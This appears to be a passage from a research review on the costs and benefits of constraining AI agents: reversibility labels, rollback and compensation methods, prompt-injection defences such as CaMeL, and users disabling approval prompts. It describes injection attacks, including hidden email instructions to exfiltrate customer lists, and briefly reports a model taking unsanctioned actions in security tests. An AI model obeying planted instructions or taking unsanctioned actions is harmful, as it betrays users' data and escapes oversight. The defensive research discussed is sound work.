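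Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools that agents can reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They put 62.1% of the tools in R0 and 21.5% in R4. R0 tools change nothing, so their large share is not evidence that agents' changes can be undone. Of the 203 tools that do change something, 57% are R4 and only 15% are R1. However, the labels reflect the broadest thing each tool can do, so a tool that runs any database command could count as R4 even if an agent mostly uses it to look up addresses.

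The labels are also uncertain. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two undecided. His ratings matched the original labels for 75 of the other 148. He rated 67 tools as harder to reverse than the original label and six as easier. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, but he put only two tools in that class. The differences came partly from different assumptions about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. Waghmare and Sufi don't treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, and one author approving an AI's suggestions is not an independent check. Still, the mismatches suggest that people will struggle to agree on which changes can be fully undone.

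Tool makers can already attach simpler labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", under the same standard. Waghmare and Sufi could compare these labels with their own for 481 tools, and the labels differed for 118 of them. The existing labels can't express compensation, so they can't distinguish an order the company can cancel for a small fee from one it can't cancel.

### From labels to prompts

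Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two public benchmarks to see when the classes would interrupt an agent. Their guard asks for approval of any action in R2 or above. It also tracks what the agent has read. Once the agent has seen data, the guard classes any call that could send data out as R4 unless its destination is on an approved list.

In 29 runs, a successful attack could be linked to a particular action. The guard flagged that action in all 29 runs, while a simple rule requiring confirmation before any change flagged it in 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have interrupted 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times, so the extra coverage added almost no interruptions.

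All 11 extra cases depend on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This is reasonable, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. But if the guard treats web visits as ordinary reading, it flags 18 attacks, the same as the simple rule. The improvement therefore came more from recognising that web visits can leak data than from sorting actions into five classes.

Flagging an action also doesn't stop it. If people answered the guard's prompts as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, they would block about four of the 29 attacks. Waghmare and Sufi say the replay doesn't measure prevented harm. It used recordings from one model, and a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

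### Restoring a file and losing a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing an agent's edit to a text file still works after someone else has changed the file. They tried three ways of removing the edit, both with and without a later change by a second writer. Each result held in all four versions of the file.

| Second writer's later change | Put back the saved file | Put it back only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the saved, edited and current versions |
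|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original | Restores the original | Restores the original |
| In another paragraph | Erases the second writer's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
| On the same line | Erases the second writer's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

Replit's one-click restore of an entire project could erase later work, just as restoring a saved copy of a file does. Merging the saved version with later changes is better, but when two people have changed the same line, somebody has to decide which words to keep.

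Other tests found undo commands that worked only under certain conditions. In Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code, the documented way to reverse a commit (a saved set of changes) restored everything the researchers measured in ordinary cases. But when the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, reversing it lost the markers that recorded the merge. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a richer editor.

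Waghmare and Sufi picked these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in general. They also made the later changes one at a time, whereas real colleagues may edit a file during the rollback.

### Save, act, test, then commit or roll back

An agent can also use undo as part of its normal work. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe a system of agents that repair failing cloud services without human help. It works in four steps:

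1. Save the current state and measure how bad the failure is.
2. Run up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. Measure the failure again.
4. Commit (keep the changes) if the failure is no worse and the system hasn't crashed. Otherwise roll back, reversing the most recent change first.

The measure of how bad things are is a weighted sum:

μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

where A is the number of active alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. In one of their examples, moving work off a machine raises μ from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, a faulty software version raises μ from 15 to 30, and STRATUS returns the system to 15. Because every attempt ends no worse than it began, any number of attempts leaves μ at or below its starting value.

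The proof assumes that every undo works perfectly. To make this assumption more plausible, STRATUS blocks actions that can't be undone or replaces them with ones that can, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. The customer database agent could do the same by marking accounts as inactive. Chen and colleagues concede that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when other systems have already reacted to a change.

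STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues credit much of its success on complex problems to its ability to undo and retry. Undo may not explain the whole improvement, since STRATUS also differs from the earlier agents in its tools and in how it divides the work. Still, the result counts against the idea that reversibility only slows agents down, because an agent that can undo a failed repair can try riskier ones.

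The guarantee covers only what μ measures. Deleting the records of 3,000 valuable customers wouldn't trigger an alert or break a machine, so μ would stay the same and STRATUS would not undo the deletion. Rolling back also can't help people who used the service while μ was 30. Testing before committing therefore works much better for a failing server than for a mistaken business decision, which may look fine until a customer complains.

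### Compensating in reverse

Some tasks pass through systems that the agent's owner doesn't control. A company can't restore an airline's database, but it can cancel a ticket. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 method to groups of agents. Each step has a compensating step C, and if step j fails, the system runs

Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

so that it reverses the latest completed step first. In a trip with a hotel, a train and then a flight, a failed flight booking would cause the system to cancel the train and then the hotel. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so a change of plan needn't cancel everything.

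Chang and Geng describe the result as a coherent return to the original state, which slightly overstates it. If the train costs $15 to cancel and the hotel $20, the company ends up with $35 less than it started with. Other people can also see and act on the bookings before the system cancels them. Compensation can fail too. If each of ten cancellations works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all ten work only about 60% of the time.

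The order of the steps therefore affects how much an agent may have to undo. If it tries to book the flight first and the booking fails, it has no hotel or train to cancel. *Revisable by Design* recommends leaving irreversible steps until late in a task and building compensating actions into the tools. It argues that no planner can reverse the effects of an irreversible action. That is true by definition, but a better planner could avoid taking the action too early.

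The same paper tests a rule for what an agent should do when a user changes the instructions partway through. The agent goes back to just before the earliest step that conflicts with the new instruction and can't be exactly reversed. Suppose a user moves an event to another city after eight steps, and the earliest such step is step five, when the agent booked a venue. The agent keeps the first four steps, cancels the booking and plans again from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this produced work about as good as starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

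Rolling back an agent's memory can make it repeat an action. If the software returns the agent to a point before it emailed a customer, the agent may send the email again. Waghmare and Sufi cite a system called ACRFence that records irreversible effects to prevent this. Errors can also occur when the action is undone but the memory is not. If an administrator restores the deleted accounts while the agent's notes still classify them as dead, the agent may delete them again next month. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works on agents that carry information from one task to the next. They found more research on storing and retrieving that information than on recovering from mistakes in it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

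### Searching for an undo before acting

STRATUS reverses changes after a bad result. *POLAR* instead looks for a way back before the agent acts. People first write down how each tool's effects could be reversed, and the program searches these rules for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed call. It gives each step a score φ between 0 and 1. Exact reversals score close to 1, compensating steps lose points for whatever they fail to recover, and irreversible actions score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

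φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

POLAR blocks the call if it scores below 0.80. If the people who wrote the rules are fully confident that a cancellation works and give it a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.9 and the agent may proceed. With a loss of 0.25, the score is 0.75 and POLAR blocks the call. Taking the minimum score across the steps makes sense, because reversing nine steps perfectly doesn't help if the tenth sent the customer list to a stranger. But POLAR doesn't run the sequence to test it, so a high score means only that an undo should exist according to the rules.

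The researchers tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. It raised the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. For four of the six models, the airline scores rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two models started with the highest scores and did worse. In the shop, their scores fell by more than half, from 0.455 to 0.213 and from 0.383 to 0.173. A simplified version of SagaLLM's method raised the score in 7 of the 18 combinations.

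The task score is a poor measure of safety, as the researchers acknowledge. A blocked call may be a mistake that a weak model was about to make, or a permanent change that the customer wanted. Refusing irreversible actions seems to help more when the agent is often wrong, though the study doesn't establish why the stronger models did worse. A company that wants irreversible work done would do better to have a person review these calls than to block them all.

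### Putting a price on lost options

Long before people connected language models to customer databases, AI safety researchers tried to give agents a general reason to avoid irreversible changes. The idea resembles the option-value argument for keeping choices open. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed relative reachability, a penalty for making states of the world harder to reach. If N(s, x) is the smallest number of steps from state s to state x, then

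R(s, x) = γ^N(s, x)

where γ is between 0 and 1, and R is zero if there is no route at all. The penalty compares the agent's state s with a baseline b, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

Here |S| is the number of possible states. The agent receives its usual reward minus a multiple of d.

Suppose a customer account can be active, archived or deleted. It takes one step to move the account between active and archived, or to delete it from either state, but a deleted account can't be recovered. Let γ be 0.9 and the baseline be leaving the account active. Archiving it lowers the reachability of "active" from 1 to 0.9, so the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deleting it lowers "active" from 1 to 0 and "archived" from 0.9 to 0, so the penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. If archiving earns a reward of 0.5 and deleting earns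 0.6, an agent that subtracts the full penalty will archive the account, because archiving totals 0.47 and deleting totals −0.03.

In 2019 Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation. It measures how an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. If Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing, the penalty is

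Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

with a scaling factor that sets its strength. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, gaining ability costs as much as losing it. An agent that gave itself an administrator's password would be able to reach more states than before, so relative reachability would charge it nothing. Attainable utility preservation would penalise it, because the password makes the agent better at many other goals. This makes the second method more relevant to loss of control. Turner and colleagues found that it reduced side effects in small grid worlds even with randomly chosen goals, and later extended it to a larger simulation based on Conway's Game of Life.

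Neither calculation is easy to apply to a real company. A database of 40,000 accounts that can each be active, archived or deleted alone has 3^40,000 possible states, a number with more than 19,000 digits. A program could group similar states together, but somebody would have to decide which differences matter. The simple average gives the wording of an address the same weight as the existence of a hospital record. The agent would also need to predict accurately what would happen if it did nothing while customers and colleagues kept acting. A disclosure may change nothing in the database, so a penalty based on the database would not count it. Hand-written classes are cruder than these formulas, but a company can use them without a model of the whole world.

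### What 0.8% means over a long task

For its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic had Claude judge a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customer traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, using the context of each call. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

This is a share of calls, and a long task contains many of them. At 0.8%, a task of 500 calls would include four irreversible ones on average. If they were spread independently, the chance of at least one would be

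1 − (1 − 0.008)^500 ≈ 98%

If 0.8% of calls are irreversible and they occur independently, the database agent's sixty calls would have about a 38% chance of including at least one. But irreversible calls almost certainly cluster, since an agent that writes to customers sends many emails while one that edits code may send none. If only one 500-call task in fifty contained any irreversible calls, those tasks would average 200 each. A 0.8% rate could therefore mean that nearly every 500-call task includes an irreversible call, or that only 2% of them do.

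The estimate could be too high or too low. Claude often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test, so some of the emails may never have reached anyone. It also saw only the context of each call, which may not show whether a usable backup existed. Long programming jobs each contributed many calls, and software engineering made up nearly half of the sample. Programmers usually keep old versions of their files, so other kinds of work may well have a higher rate of irreversible actions. Judging calls one at a time also misses reversible steps that together make a lasting change, which a later section covers.

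A reversible action can still do damage before anyone reverses it. According to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents among 16,586 reported issues, and 326 of them were of high or critical severity. More than 65% happened while the agents were fixing bugs or setting up software, routine tasks where saving a copy first is usually easy.

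If a company could identify the four irreversible calls in a 500-call task, a manager could review those carefully and ignore the rest. Waghmare and Sufi's guard prompted for about 22% of calls in the harmless runs, which would be about 109 prompts in a task of that length. The number is higher partly because the benchmarks include a lot of customer service, and partly because the guard also prompts for actions that someone could compensate for or restore with help. Limiting prompts to R4 actions would reduce the number, but only if the labels are right, and Sufi's review changed about half of the labels it checked.

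## What constraint costs in speed, finished work and adoption

Constraining agents can reduce the number of tasks they finish, slow down the people who work with them, or lead companies to delay using them. Researchers have measured the loss in finished tasks fairly well by running agents with and without a defence in controlled tests. The evidence on speed and adoption comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the findings.

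### Tasks that defended agents don't finish

Researchers often compare new defences with CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. It protects agents against instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or a web page. Suppose a manager asks an agent to read a supplier's latest email and pay the account number in it. CaMeL divides the job between two models, in a design that *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that builds on it, explains:

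1. A privileged model sees the manager's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the account number and makes the payment.
2. A quarantined model, which can't call tools, reads the email and returns the account number.
3. The software that runs the program tags the number as coming from an untrusted source.
4. Before the payment goes out, a policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

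If the email also contains a hidden instruction to send out the customer list, nothing happens, because the program has no step for that. An attacker could still supply a false account number, so CaMeL also needs the policy. But a policy that blocks payment to any account number found in an email will also block the payment the manager wanted.

These refusals leave many tasks unfinished on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL finished 18 of 48 banking runs with its policies on. It finished about twice as many with them off, roughly matching the paper's own design, Randori, whose protections were always on. TypeGuard, another system with similar policies, finished 15 of 21 messaging tasks without them and 8 with them.

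CaMeL does even worse on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of 60 shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. It finishes none of them, according to Zhang and Lu's *ATrust* (2026). Many of these tasks depend on instructions that arrive partway through, such as a shop's request for a verification code. In *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026) think CaMeL fails because it can't handle tasks that go beyond the first prompt. Its privileged model has to write the program before it sees the shop's request.

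*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a study of defences that track where data came from, found that they reduce agents' performance more on tasks with more tool calls. If each call had an independent 2% chance of a refusal that ruined the job, an agent would finish 90% of five-call tasks but only 30% of sixty-call ones. The study also found that assigning sensitive calls to particular agents can reduce this loss, because the other agents can then work without the same restrictions.

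### Defences that cost less

Stanley and colleagues built GAAP, which asks the user who may receive each piece of private data and saves the answers. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the agent make a new plan partway through a task. GAAP blocked every attack in their own tests and finished 10% fewer AgentDyn tasks than an unprotected agent. In one failure, the agent's plan included a rule never to retry a purchase, so the agent gave up when the shop asked for a one-time code and another attempt.

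GAAP's other drawbacks are larger. Across AgentDojo and AgentDyn, it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took an average of 188 seconds per task instead of 28. Stanley and colleagues assumed in these tests that the user approved every disclosure, so the times exclude any wait for a real person to respond. In a separate test, remembering the user's answers cut requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task.

Zhang and Lu report a smaller loss. Their defence starts by trusting only the user's request, then adds outside information as the task needs it. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut the attack success rate from 50% to under 4%. When there was no attack, the share of tasks finished fell by 1.67 percentage points, or one task on the 60-task benchmark.

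A defence can even increase the amount of finished work. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks where each input to a tool call came from. If a user asks to buy the same shirt again, for example, the product number has to come from the order history. If the agent tries to add diet pills because of an advertisement in an email, the system blocks the purchase.

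They tried three ways of responding to a blocked action on AgentDyn. All three cut successful attacks to about zero, but they had very different effects on the user's task:

- Ending the task at the first violation lowered the success rate by 36.2%.
- Telling the agent only that it had broken a security policy lowered the rate by 10.5%.
- Telling the agent which rule it had broken, and where to find acceptable data, raised the rate by 6.5%.

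How much work was lost when an action was blocked therefore depended mostly on what happened next. A company with a strict rule could recover much of its lost work by explaining refusals to the agent, without loosening the rule.

The 6.5% gain is probably larger than a company would see in ordinary use. Every task in the test came with an attack, so the defence could raise the success rate by keeping the agent on the user's task, but real attacks are much rarer. Summers and colleagues also had a model write rules for each task, using hand-corrected examples from the same benchmark. One model finished fewer tasks on AgentDojo because its rules were too strict.

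Some published estimates of lost performance may also be too high because they include the effects of unrelated changes or chance. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested defences for agents' memories on traffic without attacks. One defence seemed to lower accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those came from a change of model between the two tests. The remaining 1.5 points could have been chance.

A large loss of work doesn't guarantee much protection, either. In tests for *INFUSE* (2026), a defence called Progent, which restricts what each tool may do, reduced finished work by 64–75% on three of the four models for which this was measured, but produced no measurable fall in successful attacks. However, Summers and colleagues found low attack rates with Progent on AgentDyn, so its value seems to depend heavily on the attacks. Constraints that prevent this much work and provide so little protection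 are the most likely to backfire through displacement.

### Faster coding and slower review

Anthropic reports that, among business customers that have adopted Claude Code's auto mode, people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. Anthropic, which sells the product, does not say how it calculated the figure.

A rough calculation suggests that the time people spend answering prompts can't explain all of the difference. Removing the prompts would have to free a fifth of the working day, or 96 minutes out of eight hours, to raise output by 25%. If each prompt takes ten seconds to answer, that is 576 prompts a day, whereas Anthropic speaks of dozens or hundreds. Waiting could matter more, because an agent that asks for permission at six in the evening may sit idle until morning. Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight.

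The people who chose auto mode may also have been more productive already. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company for 28 months and found this pattern among early adopters of AI coding tools. Before they had any AI tools, their pull request output was nearly two standard deviations above that of other developers. If output followed a bell curve, a typical early adopter would be ahead of more than 95% of colleagues. A much weaker version of the same pattern could easily produce a 25% gap between users and non-users of auto mode.

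He and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each developer with their own earlier output. Their main estimate is that AI tools raised output by 46% at the level of use in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave averages of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Even with records of 196,212 pull requests, they couldn't estimate the size of the effect precisely, so an unexplained 25% deserves little weight.

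Their study is better evidence on what happens to human review when agents write most of the code. The company had aimed to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, total pull requests had grown by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5. If each reviewer's workload had stayed the same and every change had still needed the same review, the company could have handled only about half that many pull requests.

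It let the review rule weaken instead. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. He et al. see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss security incidents and hard-to-maintain code, which may take much longer to cause trouble.

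Agents' pull requests to public projects also get little human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by agents in popular code repositories and found no recorded review for 61%. By its counts, people took part in a recorded review of only about 16%. Some maintainers probably read the code without commenting, so the true share is higher.

### Why companies hold agents back

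Gartner (2025) is the best survey on barriers to adoption, and also the oldest. In May and June 2025, it asked 360 managers of business software at organisations with at least 250 employees about their plans for AI agents. Three-quarters were piloting or deploying some kind of agent, or had already done so, but only 15% were even considering agents that need no human oversight.

Their answers suggest that distrust was a large part of the reason. Only 19% had high or complete trust in their vendors' protection against hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact), and 74% saw agents as a new way for attackers to get in. Just 13% strongly agreed that they had the right structures to govern agents. Gartner sells advice on these issues, so it benefits when managers feel unprepared, but it doesn't depend on sales of any one safeguard.

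Many organisations also didn't know what they wanted agents for. Only 14% of the managers strongly agreed that their technical staff, business users and leaders shared a view of which problems AI would solve. Those managers were more than three times as likely to report significant value from their generative AI tools. Removing approval prompts wouldn't help a company that can't decide what to use its agent for.

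The difficulty of checking agents' work may explain more of the pace of adoption than any rule does. Programmers took up agents early, and Anthropic points out that people can test software by running it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. A hospital with no formal limits on its agents would still need a doctor to read what the agents wrote.

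By October 2026, many companies had loosened their limits on AI. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Seventy percent let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Sixty-two percent agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, so missing safeguards didn't stop most of these organisations from adopting AI.

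The only expert quoted in the article works for Illumio, which sells software that limits what attackers can reach on a network. Illumio gains if companies believe their agents have too much access, so the figures warrant some caution. The 70% could also reflect very modest changes, since a company would count even if it had only stopped approving password resets. Comparing it with Gartner's 15% doesn't measure growth, because the two surveys asked about different levels of agent autonomy.

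Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara argues that companies find it hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt the work that made it useful. They plan to tighten its permissions later, but he says "that day rarely comes". This explanation serves his employer's interests, but it is consistent with the survey. Most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat, yet only a quarter named explicit permissions as one of their two main controls.

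Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, makes the strongest claim about lost efficiency. SC Media reports Rubrik's finding that 81% of IT and security leaders think agents reduce efficiency overall, because auditing and monitoring them takes more time than they were meant to save. Rubrik uses this finding to argue for better ways to undo agents' actions, which is close to its own business.

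These leaders are also badly placed to judge the net effect. Suppose an agent saves a sales department 100 hours a week and takes the security team 30 hours to monitor. The company saves 70 hours overall, but the head of security mainly sees the 30 hours of monitoring. Rubrik's own executive says companies are shifting the burden onto the teams that keep systems running. The 81% is therefore decent evidence that monitoring burdens those teams, but poor evidence that agents waste more time than they save.

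### Freedom that agents don't use

In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic argued that people give agents less freedom than the agents can handle, and called the gap a "deployment overhang". Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted work stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The increase was gradual and didn't jump with each new model, which suggests that existing models could have worked alone for longer than people let them.

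Results inside the company show a similar pattern. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent may have needed less help because the model and the product improved, in which case better performance led to the extra freedom rather than the reverse.

Anthropic also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic concedes that this can't be compared directly with the 45 minutes, because METR measures how long the work would take a human. For example, an agent that did five hours of human work in 40 minutes would already be using all the ability METR measured.

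Even a real overhang would be weak evidence about safety. If a model succeeds at a five-hour task half the time, that rate doesn't measure whether its failures leave an untidy draft or an empty database. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly capable, which made the attack worse. Giving an agent less autonomy than it could handle can also be a sensible choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, with the user's role ranging from operator to observer. A company might reasonably require a very capable agent to ask before paying anyone.

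### Two months without a Mythos-class model

Besides limiting agents that people already have, developers can delay access to new models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it judged that the model could do too much damage. In June it released a model of the same class under safeguards, so most customers waited about two months for that level of ability.

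Nobody has published an estimate of what those months cost. A company that would have gained $100,000 a month from the model would lose $200,000 over the two months. A permanent limit that removed a tenth of the benefit would cost it $10,000 a month, and after twenty months the total would exceed the cost of the delay. A short wait can therefore cost less than an early release if it leads to a lighter limit.

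The delay helped only if the safeguards prevented harm that an April release would have caused, which can't be observed. The British security tests in July give some reason to think the danger was real, since Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions while its usual safeguards were off. The tests don't measure how often ordinary customers would have encountered such behaviour. We also can't judge from this case how much delay is worthwhile in general, because a two-month wait is very different from an open-ended one.

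### Controls that help adoption

Some controls make agents easier to use. Claude Code's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, and the ability to undo failed repairs helped STRATUS solve more problems. Companies can give such agents longer jobs because nobody has to watch each step.

Safeguards are also common where people already use agents. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls by its customers' agents came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. It considers this an upper bound because the model that made the estimate tended to overstate human involvement. Agents can therefore be heavily used with safeguards in place, but the figure doesn't show that the safeguards increased use.

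Workers seem to want some control as well. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine cites a survey in which 70% of employees were comfortable with AI acting on its own if they could step in when needed, and 30% named security or unauthorised access as a leading concern. The article doesn't say how many would be comfortable without the option to step in, so the size of its effect is unknown. People may also accept an agent in a survey and then avoid it at work.

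The article recommends starting agents on routine jobs, such as noticing that a laptop is short of storage and applying an approved fix. Employees could see and challenge what the agent had done, and riskier actions would still need approval. This would let a company build trust without making anyone approve hundreds of harmless steps.

A few of Anthropic's customers have made a similar trade with auto mode. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted it because engineers who were tired of permission prompts were starting to bypass the checks altogether. The automated check has since blocked at least one action in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, replacing lists of allowed commands that people had to maintain by hand. Anthropic chose these examples to promote the product, so they are unlikely to include customers that tried auto mode and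 went back to prompts.

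## Whether constraint drives people to less controlled systems

People who find a constraint annoying have several ways around it. A developer can switch off the safeguards in an approved agent, and an employee can turn to a tool their employer hasn't approved. A customer can move to another provider, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. The best evidence is on developers switching off safeguards, because the company that makes the agent can count how often they do it.

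### Switching off the prompts

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain shell commands without asking, according to Anthropic. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A narrow rule, such as one for a program that formats code, removes little of the protection that asking provides, but a rule that allows any Python command removes nearly all of it, because a Python program can delete files or send data out.

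Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules, like the Python one, that have the same effect. These seem to be percentages of all users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are percentages of only the users who wrote rules, about half wrote broad ones.

A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode, which turns the prompts off. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% is a poor measure of how many people abandon the prompts, because it includes anyone who once turned them off for a harmless command. The 25% is a better measure, but it is a share of sessions rather than users. If people who always use bypass mode each run four times as many sessions as other users, they make up only about 8% of users. Some of them may also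 run the agent inside a sandbox, where skipping the prompts is much less dangerous.

Even so, these figures are good evidence that friction leads people to drop a safeguard. Anthropic explains that many users write broad rules for convenience, and its automated check ignores those rules because they would let the riskiest commands through unchecked.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, gives more detail on Gusto, the payroll company that adopted the check because tired engineers were starting to bypass prompts. Martin Emde, who works on Gusto's developer tools, mostly describes delays, as work across several code repositories kept stalling on requests for folder access. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer, wanted the speed of bypass mode without the risk that a bad prompt or hidden instruction would slip through. The account doesn't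 include a count of engineers who had turned the prompts off, so it is better evidence that engineers were tempted to do so than of how common this was.

Kunsman still checks every tool call by hand when an agent is working on production infrastructure. At Nuro, the self-driving company, Kai Zhou uses the automated check for all his coding but goes back to manual review when Claude comments on a colleague's code. If most people behave like this, the work that people move to less controlled systems is less risky than average, and moving it does less harm than a simple calculation would suggest. But Anthropic chose these customers, who may be more careful than most.

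People frustrated by constraints sometimes look for a different control instead of less control. Nuro considered it too dangerous to let engineers skip permissions, so Zhou began building his own check. It sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine 90% and passed anything sensitive to a person. He dropped the project when Anthropic released its version.

### How much protection people lose

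The harm from switching off a safeguard depends on how well it worked. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous commands, spread evenly across sessions. If users keep approval prompts on in every session and refuse 14% of the dangerous commands, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 86 will run. If they turn the prompts off in a quarter of sessions, about 90 will run. For a careful team that refuses 90% of dangerous commands when prompted, the same change raises the number that run from 10 to about 33.

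In both cases the company is still better off than if it had never used prompts, in which case all 100 would have run. Switching off a safeguard usually removes its protection without making the work riskier than it was before the safeguard existed. The exception is a company that has relaxed its other defences because it was relying on the prompts.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to compare agents with their checks on and off. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Every scenario contained planted instructions for the agent to do irreversible harm, such as sending out private data.

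| Agent | Attacks that succeeded with the automated check on | Attacks that succeeded with permission checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, with three recent models | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Turning off Codex's check more than tripled the success rate of attacks against it. Turning off Claude Code's checks made almost no difference, because the models themselves resisted nearly every attack. Attacks succeeded less often against Claude Code with its checks off than against Codex with its check on, so a less controlled system isn't always more dangerous. A customer's choice of provider could matter more than whether the safeguards are on.

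Anthropic sells one of the two products, so the ranking needs independent confirmation. The test also left out protections built into the companies' own browser tools, and OpenAI released a new version of its check shortly before Anthropic published the results. The test covered only planted instructions, so it doesn't measure how often an unchecked agent would delete 3,000 good accounts through its own misjudgement.

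### Unapproved tools at work

Gartner warns that too much restriction drives people to unapproved tools. This is plausible, but TechRadar's news report on the warning, *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back*, gives no figure for how often this happens.

A count of employees who use unapproved AI would not be enough to tell us, because they have different reasons. Suppose 40 out of 100 employees do so:

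- 24 have no approved tool.
- 10 have an approved tool but prefer the one they use at home.
- 6 gave up on the approved tool because it blocked or slowed their work.

Only the last 6 left because of limits on an agent. The 24 who had no approved tool are evading a constraint if the company banned AI, but not if it simply never chose a tool. A manager who sees only the total of 40 might loosen the approved agent's permissions, which would help 6 people, when providing an approved tool would help 24.

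The amount and sensitivity of the work matter too. Ten people who paste press releases into a personal account expose the company to less risk than one who uploads the customer list. The most convincing evidence would come from a company that tightened its rules in some departments before others, in random order, and recorded how much work moved to less controlled systems each time.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

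On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, which created something like a natural experiment. Access returned in late April, and programmers in neighbouring countries kept it throughout. Using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, researchers could compare the change in Italian programmers' work with the change elsewhere (a difference-in-differences analysis).

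*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the best-known result, that software releases by Italian programmers fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. A release is a finished version that other people can install, and the figure covers only programmers who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from about 2.4%. The paper's broader measures of activity showed no significant fall.

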